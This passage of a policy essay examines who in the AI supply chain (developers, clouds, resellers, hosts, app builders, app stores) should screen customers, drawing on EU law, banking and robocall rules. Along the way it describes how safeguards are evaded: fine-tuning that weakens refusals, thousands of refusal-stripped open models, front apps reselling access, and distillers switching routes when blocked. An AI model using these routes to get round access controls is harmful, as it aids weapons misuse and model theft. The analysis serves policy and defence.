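A company that doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the original model took instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other model. The phone company's job would still use less than 1/8,000 of the lower figure.

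Anyone who modifies a model above the threshold must document the changes, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy covering those changes. If the original model had systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the new version's risks. None of these duties expressly requires customer checks.

The amount of computing a job uses is a reasonable trigger for paperwork but a poor measure of danger, because a small job can weaken a model's safeguards. The European Commission calls its one-third test only indicative, so it could argue that a small job had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the test as if it were the only way for someone who modifies a model to become a provider. Neither the test nor the FAQ is binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of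 the Act.

It is also unclear who counts as the modifier when a customer uses a fine-tuning service. The European Commission would decide case by case, and suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor. If so, OpenAI would probably be the modifier when a customer fine-tunes one of its closed models, because OpenAI keeps the parameters. A screening law should name fine-tuning services explicitly, and whether it applies should depend on what the base model can do, not on the size of the fine-tuning job.

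### How good the downloadable models are

People who use open-weight models may not need any company that could refuse to serve them, and the developer can't take a released model back or repair its safeguards. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints".

This gap matters because open models are only months behind the best closed models. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not.

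Open models lagged by six to seven months in cyber abilities in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The leading open model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack, before users received the fixes.

A developer's check on a new cyber ability is therefore most useful for perhaps half a year. Defenders can use that time to find and repair flaws, so the check may be well worth having, but it can't keep the ability scarce permanently.

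Safeguards on open models are also easy to avoid, because other people have already removed them. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counted more than 9,000 models on the repository Hugging Face whose names indicate that somebody has removed their refusals. Some have been downloaded millions of times. Safety researchers use some of these models, so the downloads don't show how many people want to use them for harm.

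### Where the model runs

A downloaded model has to run somewhere, and the choice of hardware determines whether any company is left to screen the user.

| Where the model runs | Who could screen the user | What that company can see |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own hardware | Nobody | Nothing |
| Servers rented from a compute host | The compute host | Who pays and how many chips they use, but normally not the prompts |
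| A hosting company's API | The hosting company | The account and every prompt |

Hosting companies such as Together and Fireworks run open-weight models and charge for the answers, much as AWS does with Claude. Their customers don't need any hardware or much technical skill.

The largest open models are too big for most people to run at home. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures place it within one generation of the American frontier. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the memory of a server with eight H100s, so a user would need about three such servers. Almost no household has that much hardware, but it is only about 3 percent of the threshold in the November chip rule, so the rule would give a compute host no reason to question the customer.

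In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Screening by hosting companies may therefore be useful for only some months after an open model first gains a given ability, until a smaller model that customers can run on their own computers has it too.

### What hosts and repositories could do

A hosting company could use the same kinds of classifiers that developers use to block dangerous prompts, or to answer them only for verified customers, but it has little commercial reason to do so. Two hosts that run Kimi K3 sell the same product, so a security researcher annoyed by one host's refusals can switch to the other without losing any quality. When AWS sells Claude, Anthropic can insist on safeguards, but the developer of an open model has much less control over who runs it. Kraakman thought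 a legal duty might be necessary in this situation.

Some refused customers would move to rented servers or to a host abroad. Moonshot also sells access to its own models, and an American duty on hosts wouldn't bind it in China. As with closed models, refusals would do more to stop casual wrongdoers than organised ones.

Repositories are in a weaker position to screen users because they store files and don't see how people use them. Hugging Face could ask for identification before a download. The European Commission accepts that a developer may verify users and still count as open source, as long as the checks don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A check meant to exclude everyone in China would probably fail that condition.

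The larger difficulty is that an open-source licence, as the Commission defines it, must also let anyone who has the model pass it on, so one verified user could lawfully give copies to a thousand unverified ones. Developers of models with systemic risk could forbid redistribution without losing the EU's open-source exemptions, because those exemptions don't cover such models. But a licence is unlikely to deter somebody who wants to spread a dangerous model.

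A repository could also remove particular models. It can recognise an exact copy of a file automatically, but any further training changes the parameters, so an altered model no longer matches the original. Taking down the 9,000 models without refusals would make them harder for casual users to find. It would also hinder the researchers who use them, and the uploaders could repost them under less obvious names.

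The developer has much more influence before release, when it can test the model and decide what to publish. Anthropic has experimented with removing information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from training data, and with confining such knowledge to parts of a model that the developer can switch off. If these methods work well enough, a developer could publish a model for anyone to download without its most dangerous knowledge. That would do more to prevent misuse than any check on downloads, though it would be less useful against cyberattacks, since much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write it.

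American law can't easily require this of Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open models. In July 2026, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in such models, and that Beijing was considering export restrictions. The draft rules that China's commerce ministry published in October exempt technology already public through open-source releases.

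### Whether to leave open models alone

One argument against restricting open models is that outside researchers need the parameters to study how a model works and to test defences. For instance, Engels and Nanda compared Gemini with Olmo, an open model. Open models also benefit users with confidential data, such as hospitals, which can run them on their own machines without sending patient records to anyone.

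Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large developers. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models there in 2026. Most of those users are presumably doing ordinary work, and screening them all would be expensive and add very little safety.

Much of the industry opposes restrictions on open-weight models. Masnick (2026), in *open weights*, describes a letter Nvidia organised against them. OpenAI and Google signed it after their absence attracted attention, but Anthropic did not. Masnick accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to forbid everything that makes open models good. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to the people who run open models and Anthropic sells only closed ones.

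The strongest argument against a broad screening duty is that people could get the models elsewhere. Just Security argues that denying others access is unlikely to work when developers around the world publish, adapt and fine-tune models. If the United States required repositories to screen their customers, existing copies would stay in use and new uploads might move abroad.

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish model parameters might also violate the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether parameters are speech, but thinks any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required protections that included a quick decision and prompt review by a court. Requiring a company that runs a model for paying customers to screen them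 is easier to defend, because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing the parameters.

These arguments are persuasive against screening everyone who downloads an open model, but much weaker against a narrow duty on hosting companies. The duty could cover only listed capabilities, such as writing working attacks on widely used software, and only models too large to run on ordinary hardware. A host would verify customers only when they asked for restricted help. Researchers could still download the parameters, and the hospital could still run the model itself.

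The benefit would be modest, and for each capability it would last only until a model that fits on a consumer graphics card could do the same thing.

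## App builders and the final user

An app builder usually knows more than anyone upstream about why people use the model, because it designed the product for a purpose. A question about growing a dangerous bacterium would be routine in software for hospital laboratory staff but odd in a study app for 15-year-olds. The model's developer sees the same words in both cases. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* tells app builders that "you are best positioned to address risks specific to your deployment". That is broadly right, although Anthropic benefits when app builders do this work.

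Many app builders have only a few staff, and perhaps nobody who has investigated a suspicious user. They can't see what their users do in other apps, so a person banned from one can simply sign up for another. They also have little reason to question new users, since every extra step at sign-up drives some away.

### What developers ask of app builders

Until October 2022, app builders needed OpenAI's approval, and until November 2022 they had to register their apps, according to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). OpenAI then switched from checking apps individually to monitoring for violations. The policy that took effect on 20 November 2026 requires approval again, but only for services that let third parties "directly access" OpenAI's models. An app that only uses a model to power its own features does not need approval.

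In its services agreement, OpenAI (2025) makes the app builder responsible for whatever users do through the app, but doesn't generally require the builder to find out who they are. The "Know your customer" section of OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises builders to make users log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further.

OpenAI already supports the kind of anonymous customer code that a reseller could send to AWS. An app builder can create this code, called a safety identifier, by scrambling a user's email address, then attach it to that user's requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if an app without identifiers repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. With identifiers, OpenAI can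 block just the user responsible.

A reseller can also pass the codes on. OpenRouter's *User tracking* says the routing service scrambles an app's identifiers again and sends them upstream. If the app supplies none, all of its users share one identity upstream.

Safety identifiers are a cheap and fairly private way to trace misuse, but OpenAI only recommends them. App builders create the identifiers, so a dishonest builder could give ten people 10,000 of them. A blocked user can also open a new account unless the app prevents it. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an identifier, which is hard on anyone it blocks by mistake.

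Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to people who use Claude inside another company's product, including customers who buy through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller. It sets extra conditions for sensitive uses. For example, if an app gives someone personal medical or legal advice, a qualified person must review the advice first and the recipient must know that AI produced it.

Anthropic restricts its own consumer apps to adults but lets other companies build products for minors on its models. It expects those companies to add safeguards, which may include age verification, and says it will audit them periodically. A company with a persistently high rate of violations may lose its account.

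Most of these conditions are meant to prevent accidents and bad advice. A qualified doctor can satisfy the review requirement without anyone checking the doctor's intentions. Contracts also bind a builder only while it uses that developer's models. A builder that dislikes Anthropic's terms can avoid them by switching to an open-weight model, unless the law imposes the same duty for every model.

### Age checks for AI companions

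The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* would put a legal duty on the company that offers a chatbot to the public. The version that Senator Josh Hawley and others introduced in October 2025 required every chatbot user to open an account and prove their age. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 30 April 2026 and reported a narrower version on 11 May.

The narrower version requires accounts and age checks only for AI companions. These are chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or emotional interaction by showing affection, discussing the user's feelings, or adopting a persistent character. Companies would have to keep minors out and freeze existing companion accounts until they verified that the user was an adult. Typing in a birth date would not be enough to verify age. Each violation could cost up to $250,000, and a company would still be liable if it hired an outside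 firm to do the checks.

Civil-liberties groups object to the whole approach. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* quotes Fight for the Future calling the bill "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks". The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that it "could require age gates even for search engines that use AI". Ashkhen Kazaryan of The Future of Free Speech argued that an ID requirement burdens adults' speech as well as children's.

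The committee's changes address much of the EFF's objection, because search engines don't normally simulate friendship with users. But adults who want a companion chatbot would still have to prove their age, so Kazaryan's objection remains. A general chatbot that talks users through a divorce might also count as a companion, and its owner might check every user's age to be safe.

The bill has been on the Senate calendar since May, with no sign of a full Senate vote. The House passed its own package of child-safety measures in late June, and a Senate committee advanced four other proposals on 5 August. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, several senators have called the House package "toothless", so it is hard to predict what either chamber will accept.

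Even if it passed, the GUARD Act would help little with the three aims of customer screening. Its age checks would establish whether a user is an adult, and most people who would misuse a model for weapons or distillation are adults. The Act would also forbid companies to share the age-check data, so an app builder could not use that data to warn a developer about a user.

### The EU's nudification ban

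Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned certain AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), applies to a system's provider if the system is meant to produce such material, or if producing it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A company or professional that uses another provider's system breaks the ban only by using it to produce such material.

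An app builder that releases an image editor under its own name is normally the provider. It can't avoid the ban by calling the product a fashion app if anyone can readily use it to undress a stranger in a photo. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, list possible safeguards such as filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, but don't mention identity checks on customers. A product designed for intimate images needs a way to collect proof of consent from the person pictured, who may not be the customer.

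The ban applies to companies of every size, but the maximum fine is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a smaller company, the limit is whichever is lower. The company behind a nudification app, with €1 million in annual sales, therefore risks a fine of at most €70,000, though a handful of people can run an app that harms thousands.

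The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until 8 January 2027.

### Who is responsible under Article 25

Article 25 of the EU AI Act shifts responsibility to an app builder that turns a general tool into a high-risk one. "High-risk" mostly means uses that can seriously affect people's lives, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. If an app builder adapts a general-purpose chatbot to mark school exams, for example, the builder becomes the provider of the exam-marking system and takes on duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one.

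The original provider must then give the builder the information and technical access it needs, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The builder and its suppliers must also agree in writing on what each supplier will provide. Article 25 is a useful model for screening because it gives the main responsibility to the company that chooses the purpose and requires companies upstream to help, but it doesn't require anyone to check customers.

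These rules do not apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendment, the EU postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as exam marking, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### What app stores have to do

None of these measures clearly requires an app store to screen an app's users. Apple and Google, which run the two largest stores, seem well placed to do so because they often have a customer's payment card details and sometimes proof of age.

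Under the GUARD Act, a companion app could rely on age information from an app store if the store had taken it from a verified identity document. The bill does not require the store to collect that information or pass it on. It treats stores as a source of evidence about age, separate from the companies that must check it, though a prosecutor might argue that a store itself "makes publicly available" the chatbots it lists.

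The nudification ban covers putting a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A store that lists another company's app normally does none of these, though it may have to act on complaints under the EU's separate rules for online platforms. Article 25 wouldn't make a store responsible for an exam-marking app that the builder sells under its own name. The store might still count as a distributor of a high-risk system and have to check that the app has the required marking and documents, but that check wouldn't cover the people who download it.

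App stores could help by doing more about apps whose harmful purpose is obvious from the listing. They can't judge individual requests well because they don't see the prompts. An app builder can also avoid the stores by running its product as a website.

### A homework helper and a laboratory planner

Take two imaginary apps. The first helps schoolchildren with their homework and has a million users. The second helps biologists plan experiments and sends instructions to laboratory robots. It has 200 users, some of whom work with dangerous viruses, and the developer has relaxed its biology safeguards for them. The five questions for choosing a screener give very different answers:

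| | Homework helper | Laboratory planner |
|---|---|---|
| What can the builder see? | School year, subject and questions | The scientist, the institution and the planned experiment |
| What can it stop? | A question unrelated to schoolwork | A single experiment or a whole project |
| Does it gain or lose by acting? | It loses sign-ups if it asks for documents | It may lose a large customer, but laboratories are used to safety paperwork |
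| What does a check cost? | Little per child, but a lot in total | A lot per scientist, but little in total |
| How easily can a refused user go round it? | Very easily, through any general chatbot | With more difficulty, since few products offer the same help |

As an invented example, suppose an identity check on the homework helper costs $2 per user and wrongly excludes one child in ten, because many children have no suitable document. If each excluded child loses $100 of value, the total cost is $12 per user. Suppose also that the check catches 60 percent of wrongdoers, but 99 percent of the people it catches get the same answers elsewhere. The check prevents only 0.6 percent of the harm, so it is worthwhile only if the expected harm without it is at least $2,000 per user.

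Checking a scientist, the institution and the project might cost $200. If the check wrongly refuses one honest scientist in a hundred, and each refusal costs that scientist $10,000, the total cost is $300 per user. With the same catch rate and displacement of 50 percent, the check prevents 30 percent of the harm, so it is worthwhile if the expected harm is at least $1,000 per user. Checking children who want help with homework would therefore make sense only if they were, on average, at least twice as dangerous as scientists who can get help with viruses.

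A law that applied only to apps with more than 100,000 users would get both cases wrong, because it would make the homework helper collect a million identity documents and exempt the laboratory planner. A duty based on function could instead cover any app that gives users restricted help with listed organisms, even if it has only 200 users. The homework helper would still need safeguards for children, but it wouldn't have to identify every child.

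If screening duties depend on an app's function, the function has to be relevant to weapons risk. Under the EU AI Act, a homework helper whose marks count towards a school qualification could be high-risk, while the laboratory planner isn't on the list of high-risk uses. That list mainly covers decisions that affect people's safety and rights, so it would be a poor basis for deciding who should screen for weapons.

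Anthropic's existing conditions come closer. They apply when a model controls equipment that releases or mixes hazardous biological or chemical materials without human approval. A qualified person must be able to stop the equipment, and its physical limits must not depend on the model. Routine automation with harmless materials in enclosed instruments is exempt. Plans that a qualified person reviews before carrying them out are also exempt, although a malicious scientist might use the planner in this way. A screening duty would therefore have to cover planning as well as control of the robots.

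Definitions based on function also encourage lobbying. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are seeking state chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products. One way to limit this is to consider what a system foreseeably does as well as its stated purpose, as the nudification ban does. General assistants are harder to classify because the same product can help with both fractions and viruses, so the duty for them should depend on the help a user requests.

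### Apps that are fronts for resale

An unauthorised reseller can pose as an app builder. It might register a "writing assistant" with a plausible website, but let its customers send any prompt through a hidden API, as a transfer station does.

OpenAI's policy would require prior approval for such a service, and Anthropic's forbids unauthorised resale and misrepresenting which product is making the requests. Both rules can be enforced only if somebody notices a violation. An ordinary writing assistant sends similar instructions with each request, and its users mostly ask for help with text. A front may send long programming sessions in several languages, thousands of maths problems and no consistent instructions from the app. If all of this arrives under one safety identifier, or under identifiers that change with every request, the developer has a good reason to ask questions.

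These signs aren't proof, because a popular general-purpose chat app also gets questions on every subject. OpenAI's distinction between direct access and an app feature is also blurry for a product that is little more than a text box. And the company running the model may not have kept the prompts, as with some models on Bedrock.

An app store may know that only 40 people have downloaded the writing assistant, while the developer sees five million requests a month from it. Neither figure is suspicious alone, but together they would justify an inquiry, even though the app might have many users on the web. An investigator could also buy access through the suspected front, send an unusual sentence and ask the developer to search its incoming traffic for that sentence. If it appeared under the writing assistant's account, the developer would know which account to close.

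## Ways of dividing the duty along the chain

Suppose Anthropic refuses to serve a Chinese laboratory, which then buys Claude from a reseller that gets it from a cloud provider. The reseller can ask the laboratory for documents, the cloud provider can read its prompts, and Anthropic knows best what a distillation campaign looks like. A law could divide the screening between them in three basic ways:

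- One company has the whole duty and the others have none.
- Every company makes a full check of the final user.
- The company that deals with the user makes the check. The others may rely on it, but they have to verify that the company really does it.

### What a second check adds

A full check by every company looks safest, because a wrongdoer has to get past all of them. Suppose the reseller's check and the cloud provider's check each catch 60 percent of wrongdoers. If the checks are independent, the cloud provider catches 60 percent of the wrongdoers whom the reseller missed, and together they catch 84 percent:

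1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.84

If the cloud provider relies only on the reseller's check, it catches nobody new and the total stays at 60 percent, though the paperwork may show two checks either way.

In practice, checks by different companies are rarely independent. A forged passport that fools the reseller will probably fool the cloud provider too. The cloud provider has a better chance of catching the fraud if it looks at different evidence, such as 500 accounts that all use the same prompt template.

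In the earlier example of a million applicants, 100 of them wrongdoers, a second check would also add about $7 million in fees and wrongful refusals. If it were fully independent of the first, it would catch 24 of the 40 wrongdoers who passed the first check. Half of those 24 would get help elsewhere, so the second check would prevent $12 million of harm. To cover its cost, it would have to catch at least 14 of the 40, or 35 percent.

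The 60 percent is an average, and barred buyers don't pick resellers at random. If one reseller in ten checks nobody, they will go to that one, and the first check will catch none of them. The cloud provider's own check would then raise the share caught from zero to 60 percent. A second check is therefore most valuable when the first company is careless or dishonest.

### How banks deal with other banks' customers

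International payments raise the same problem. A bank in Tallinn (the respondent) usually sends dollars through an account at a bank in New York (the correspondent). A large correspondent may serve thousands of respondents, each with many customers the correspondent has never met.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) covers this arrangement in its Recommendation 13. The correspondent has to learn the respondent's line of business, its reputation, how well its regulator supervises it, and whether anyone has investigated it for money laundering. It also has to assess the respondent's controls. But FATF's *Guidance on Correspondent Banking Services* (2016) says there is "no expectation, intention or requirement" for the correspondent to check the respondent's customers. Instead, the correspondent monitors the payments, and if one looks odd, it asks the respondent about it and perhaps about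 the customer behind it.

The FATF spelled this out because the phrase "know your customer's customer" had confused banks. Some were cutting off entire countries or classes of customer instead of managing the risk, which regulators call de-risking. Low profits and fear of fines also contributed to de-risking, which may push payments into channels with less regulation, or none. A cloud provider that had to answer for every user of every reseller might similarly drop small resellers, and some of their customers would end up at transfer stations.

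Under Recommendation 16, the sender's bank attaches the sender's details to a payment, and the banks after it pass them on. FATF (2025) revised the rule to clarify who must include the information and who must keep it unchanged. Cross-border payments between individuals of more than $1,000 or €1,000 will need standard details, such as name, address and date of birth. Countries have until the end of 2030 to apply the changes.

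An anonymous customer code attached to every prompt could serve much the same purpose as a name and birth date, without the gross invasion of privacy. A law would have to require that each customer's code stay the same and that each company be able to trace it back to whoever sent the request. Otherwise a reseller could issue a new code for each prompt.

In Recommendation 17, FATF (2012) allows a bank to rely on another firm's work to identify a customer, find the beneficial owner and learn what the relationship is for. The bank must get this information immediately and be able to get copies of the documents without delay. It must also satisfy itself that the other firm is supervised and has proper procedures for checking customers. It can't rely on the other firm to monitor the customer, and it is still responsible if the other firm's check was bad.

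Recommendation 17 suits a customer whom two firms share. For example, if a security researcher who has an account with a cloud provider applies to Anthropic's cyber programme, Anthropic could accept the cloud provider's identity check while remaining responsible for the result. Recommendation 13 better suits a reseller's 10,000 users, who have no account with the cloud provider. Resellers would also fail one of the conditions for reliance today because no regulator supervises how they check customers, which is another argument for making them register.

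### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

When Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, bought Finland's Sampo Bank in 2007, it acquired an Estonian business that served many customers living outside Estonia, including in Russia. These customers brought in more than half of the Estonian branch's profits, and they needed access to American banks to make payments in dollars.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted as part of its guilty plea, describes how each institution trusted the one before it:

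- Some of the branch's customers were unregulated intermediaries that moved money for third parties the branch didn't know.
- The branch opened accounts with minimal checks, and its staff sometimes created shell companies for customers in exchange for a "consulting fee".
- In 2012 the Danish regulator passed on concerns from its Estonian counterpart. A compliance executive at head office replied by repeating claims from a memo that the branch had written, without checking them.
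- The Danish regulator had itself assured the American authorities that Danske met its requirements, according to the same executive.
- Three American banks asked for regular updates on the branch's controls and about particular suspicious payments. They received false answers.

One of the American banks warned the branch in 2008 against rearranging customers' activities to avoid the bank's monitoring. In 2013 the same bank noted internally that the business lacked transparency and involved financial intermediaries. The branch assured the bank that it had automatic monitoring, visited clients and banned third-party agents, but none of this was true. About $160 billion passed through the American banks between 2007 and 2016.

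Head office could have monitored the branch's payments directly by moving the branch to Danske's central computer system, but in 2008 the executive board decided that this would "simply be too expensive". In 2013 another compliance executive suggested bringing in "independent" reviewers, but the bank didn't. A whistleblower at the branch then forced the bank to act. Auditors from head office went through customer files in early 2014 and within days confirmed that some customers were shell companies with false or insufficient information on file. Earlier audits, done mostly by the branch's own employees, had reached different conclusions.

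So asking the respondent questions, as Recommendation 13 requires, wasn't enough, but looking at a few files was, and that took days. A cloud provider could do something similar by picking 50 of a reseller's customer codes at random and asking for the records behind them. Assuming the provider could recognise false papers, the sample would miss them all about 0.5 percent of the time (0.9⁵⁰) if one customer in ten had them, and about 95 percent of the time if only one in a thousand did. Sampling can therefore expose a bad reseller, but it is unlikely to find a single laboratory among a good reseller's customers.

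One bank's refusal also did little to stop other banks from serving the branch. According to Graphic News' *Escândalo de dinheiro sujo na Europa*, JPMorgan stopped handling the branch's payments in July 2013 because of concerns about the foreign customers, and Bank of America replaced it. Deutsche Bank stayed until August 2015.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks* records that Danske pleaded guilty in December 2022 to defrauding the American banks and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion. The heaviest liability therefore fell on the institution that lied. That is fair, but such liability only deters a company with a lot to lose. A relay in Hong Kong with a dozen customers could close, and then the only company left to hold responsible would be the one that had supplied it.

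### Robocalls

Phone companies are in some ways a closer comparison than banks, because calls are cheap, numerous and automatic, and many small resellers carry them. A scam call may start with one company and pass through several more before reaching the recipient's phone company. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, requires the first company to know the caller. Every company in the path must also know its "upstream provider", the company that passed it the call. The FCC at first applied the second duty only to companies that bring foreign calls into the country, but extended it to the rest in 2023.

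Phone companies also pass information along with a call. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2023) describes STIR/SHAKEN, a system that carries authenticated caller ID along the call's entire path. The first company adds a digital signature and a grade. An A means that it knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number, while a C means that it can vouch for neither. The company that collected the customer's documents keeps them, which makes this a better template for AI than a payment message containing a name and address.

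The results have been poor. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) cites an analysis in which 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls examined, so the worst offenders seem easy to identify. It also cites a filing in which the ten companies that generated the most robocalls had given 89.4 percent of their calls an A. Companies grade their own calls, and carriers that earn money from each call have little reason to turn away the companies upstream. In one case, investigators repeatedly traced scam calls to a provider called SK Teleco and told the companies that carried them, but those companies kept accepting its traffic.

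The current rule tells a phone company to take "reasonable and effective steps" but lets it choose them. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a list. A phone company would have to:

- identify everyone who owns at least 10 percent of the upstream provider
- speak to at least one of its owners or leaders
- ask whether another company has refused to serve it
- look for similarities with providers whose calls were under scrutiny, in case it is one of them under a new name
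- keep monitoring its calls, and cut it off if it is probably sending illegal ones

The proposal is stricter about providers than about ordinary callers, partly because there are fewer providers. The FCC counted 10,872 providers and 471 million phone connections, or about 43,000 connections per provider. The ratio for AI is unknown, but a cloud provider must have far fewer resellers than those resellers have users.

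A phone company could hire a specialist to do the checks but would remain responsible for them, much as a bank does under Recommendation 17. The FCC also asked whether a company should be able to skip some checks if the body that oversees STIR/SHAKEN had already approved the provider, but worried that the company would then lack the information to notice later inconsistencies. The same worry applies to a cloud provider that accepts a reseller's registration number and asks for nothing else.

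TransNexus' *FCC Know-Your-Upstream-Provider and SHAKEN rules adopted* describes another part of the proposal as perhaps the most important. The company with the direct relationship to the caller, even a reseller, would have to choose the grade. Despite the article's title, the FCC has only adopted the proposal for comment, so nobody knows yet whether a stricter version would work. But the present rules show that a vague duty to know the company upstream achieves little when the company downstream profits from not checking.

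### One laboratory under each design

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing wants Claude's answers as training data, but the law bars the laboratory and any company it owns from using Claude. Its subsidiary in Singapore, which calls itself a consulting firm, opens an account with an American reseller that buys access to Claude from a cloud provider.

If Anthropic alone has the duty, it has to identify a user with whom it has no contract. It could require the cloud provider and the reseller to pass on the user's details, or stop cloud providers from selling to resellers. If it faces a large penalty for every mistake, it may well stop the sales to resellers. A cloud provider that notices thousands of suspicious maths problems has no duty to act. A duty on the reseller alone would be easier to carry out, since the reseller can ask the subsidiary who owns it. But no other company would have to check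 if the reseller believed a lie or didn't care.

If all three companies run a full check, the subsidiary sends the same documents three times. This could help, because Anthropic might recognise a director's name from an earlier campaign. But if the subsidiary has hired a respectable local director and hidden its parent, all three may accept it. Every honest customer of the reseller, including the student with a chemistry question, would also have to go through three checks.

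Under the third design, the reseller asks the subsidiary about its owners and its plans. The subsidiary claims to be locally owned and says it will summarise reports for clients. The reseller assigns the subsidiary a code and attaches it to the subsidiary's requests. Three weeks later, the cloud provider finds 400,000 reasoning problems under that code and asks the reseller to explain. The reseller asks the subsidiary, gets no convincing answer and closes the account. If the reseller doesn't reply, the cloud provider blocks the code itself, and a reseller that repeatedly fails to reply loses its access.

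| | Anthropic alone | Full check by all three | Reseller checks, others verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks about the owner? | Anthropic, through two other companies | All three | The reseller |
| Who knows about the suspicious prompts? | The cloud provider, which need not act | The cloud provider, and Anthropic if it receives them | The cloud provider, which must ask the reseller about them |
| Who refuses? | Anthropic, probably by cutting off the reseller | Whichever company finds the problem first | The reseller, or the cloud provider if the reseller doesn't act |
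| Who is liable if the laboratory gets through? | Anthropic | All three, so each may blame the others | The reseller for a bad check, and the cloud provider if it didn't verify the reseller or ignored the signs |

The third design is the best of these, but only if the cloud provider can be held liable. The FCC is considering whether to hold a phone company liable if it "knew or should have known" about an upstream provider's illegal calls. A similar standard would protect a cloud provider that sampled the reseller's files and was fooled by a good forgery, but not one that saw the 400,000 problems and asked no questions. Anthropic would sell only through cloud providers that carry out these checks, and would tell them what a new campaign looks like.

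The FCC's proposal would give an upstream provider five business days' notice and written reasons before it loses service. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba ran at about 3 million exchanges every five days, so a cloud provider should be able to block a suspicious code at once and explain afterwards. Notice makes more sense when the provider is cutting off a whole reseller, because thousands of innocent customers may need to find another supplier.

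The laboratory could still spread its work over ten resellers and several clouds, and the companies would notice only if they compared notes.

### Sharing warnings

In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI asked companies to correlate activity across developers, clouds and routing services. The agencies said the distillers use software that automatically switches routes when a company blocks one. A distiller who loses access to Anthropic may therefore move to a cloud within minutes, so a warning delayed a week by legal review would be of little use.

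If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed on which customers to refuse, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott by competitors that violates antitrust law. CNAS cites a 2014 precedent, in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that "properly designed" sharing of information about cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is technical and limited, and has nothing to do with prices. Congress added an antitrust exemption for such sharing in 2015. But distillers mostly misuse a paid service instead of breaking into a network, so neither the guidance nor the exemption clearly covers information about them. CNAS wants the two agencies to issue similar guidance for distillation.

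That guidance should be easy to justify if companies share evidence and then decide separately what to do. For example, one company could tell the others that 40 accounts used the same payment card, and each could decide how to respond. A shared blacklist that every member had to follow would be much harder to defend.

The Stored Communications Act is the other worry. It restricts disclosing the contents of communications more tightly than disclosing customer records, which a provider may generally share with anyone except a government body. Telling another company about an account's payment card or internet address may be less of a problem than developers fear, although their own privacy promises and foreign privacy laws could still prevent it. Sharing prompts is harder, as is passing records to the NSA. CNAS concedes that guidance can clarify the Act's exceptions but not widen them.

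CNAS suggests that companies exchange hashes, short codes calculated from prompts, without revealing the prompts. Social media companies already do this with terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Terrorists recirculate the same video, but a distiller can reword each prompt, which completely changes an ordinary hash. A hash that tolerates small changes would catch more campaigns but also more innocent users. It might also reveal enough about the prompt for a court to treat the hash as content.

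The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has begun letting its members share information about distillation. CNAS considers it a plausible base for a faster system but noted in June 2026 that xAI was not a member. CNAS would also admit routing services such as OpenRouter for this purpose only. These services may hesitate to tell developers who their customers are, since a developer could try to sell to those customers directly. The forum would therefore have to keep warnings away from its members' sales staff.

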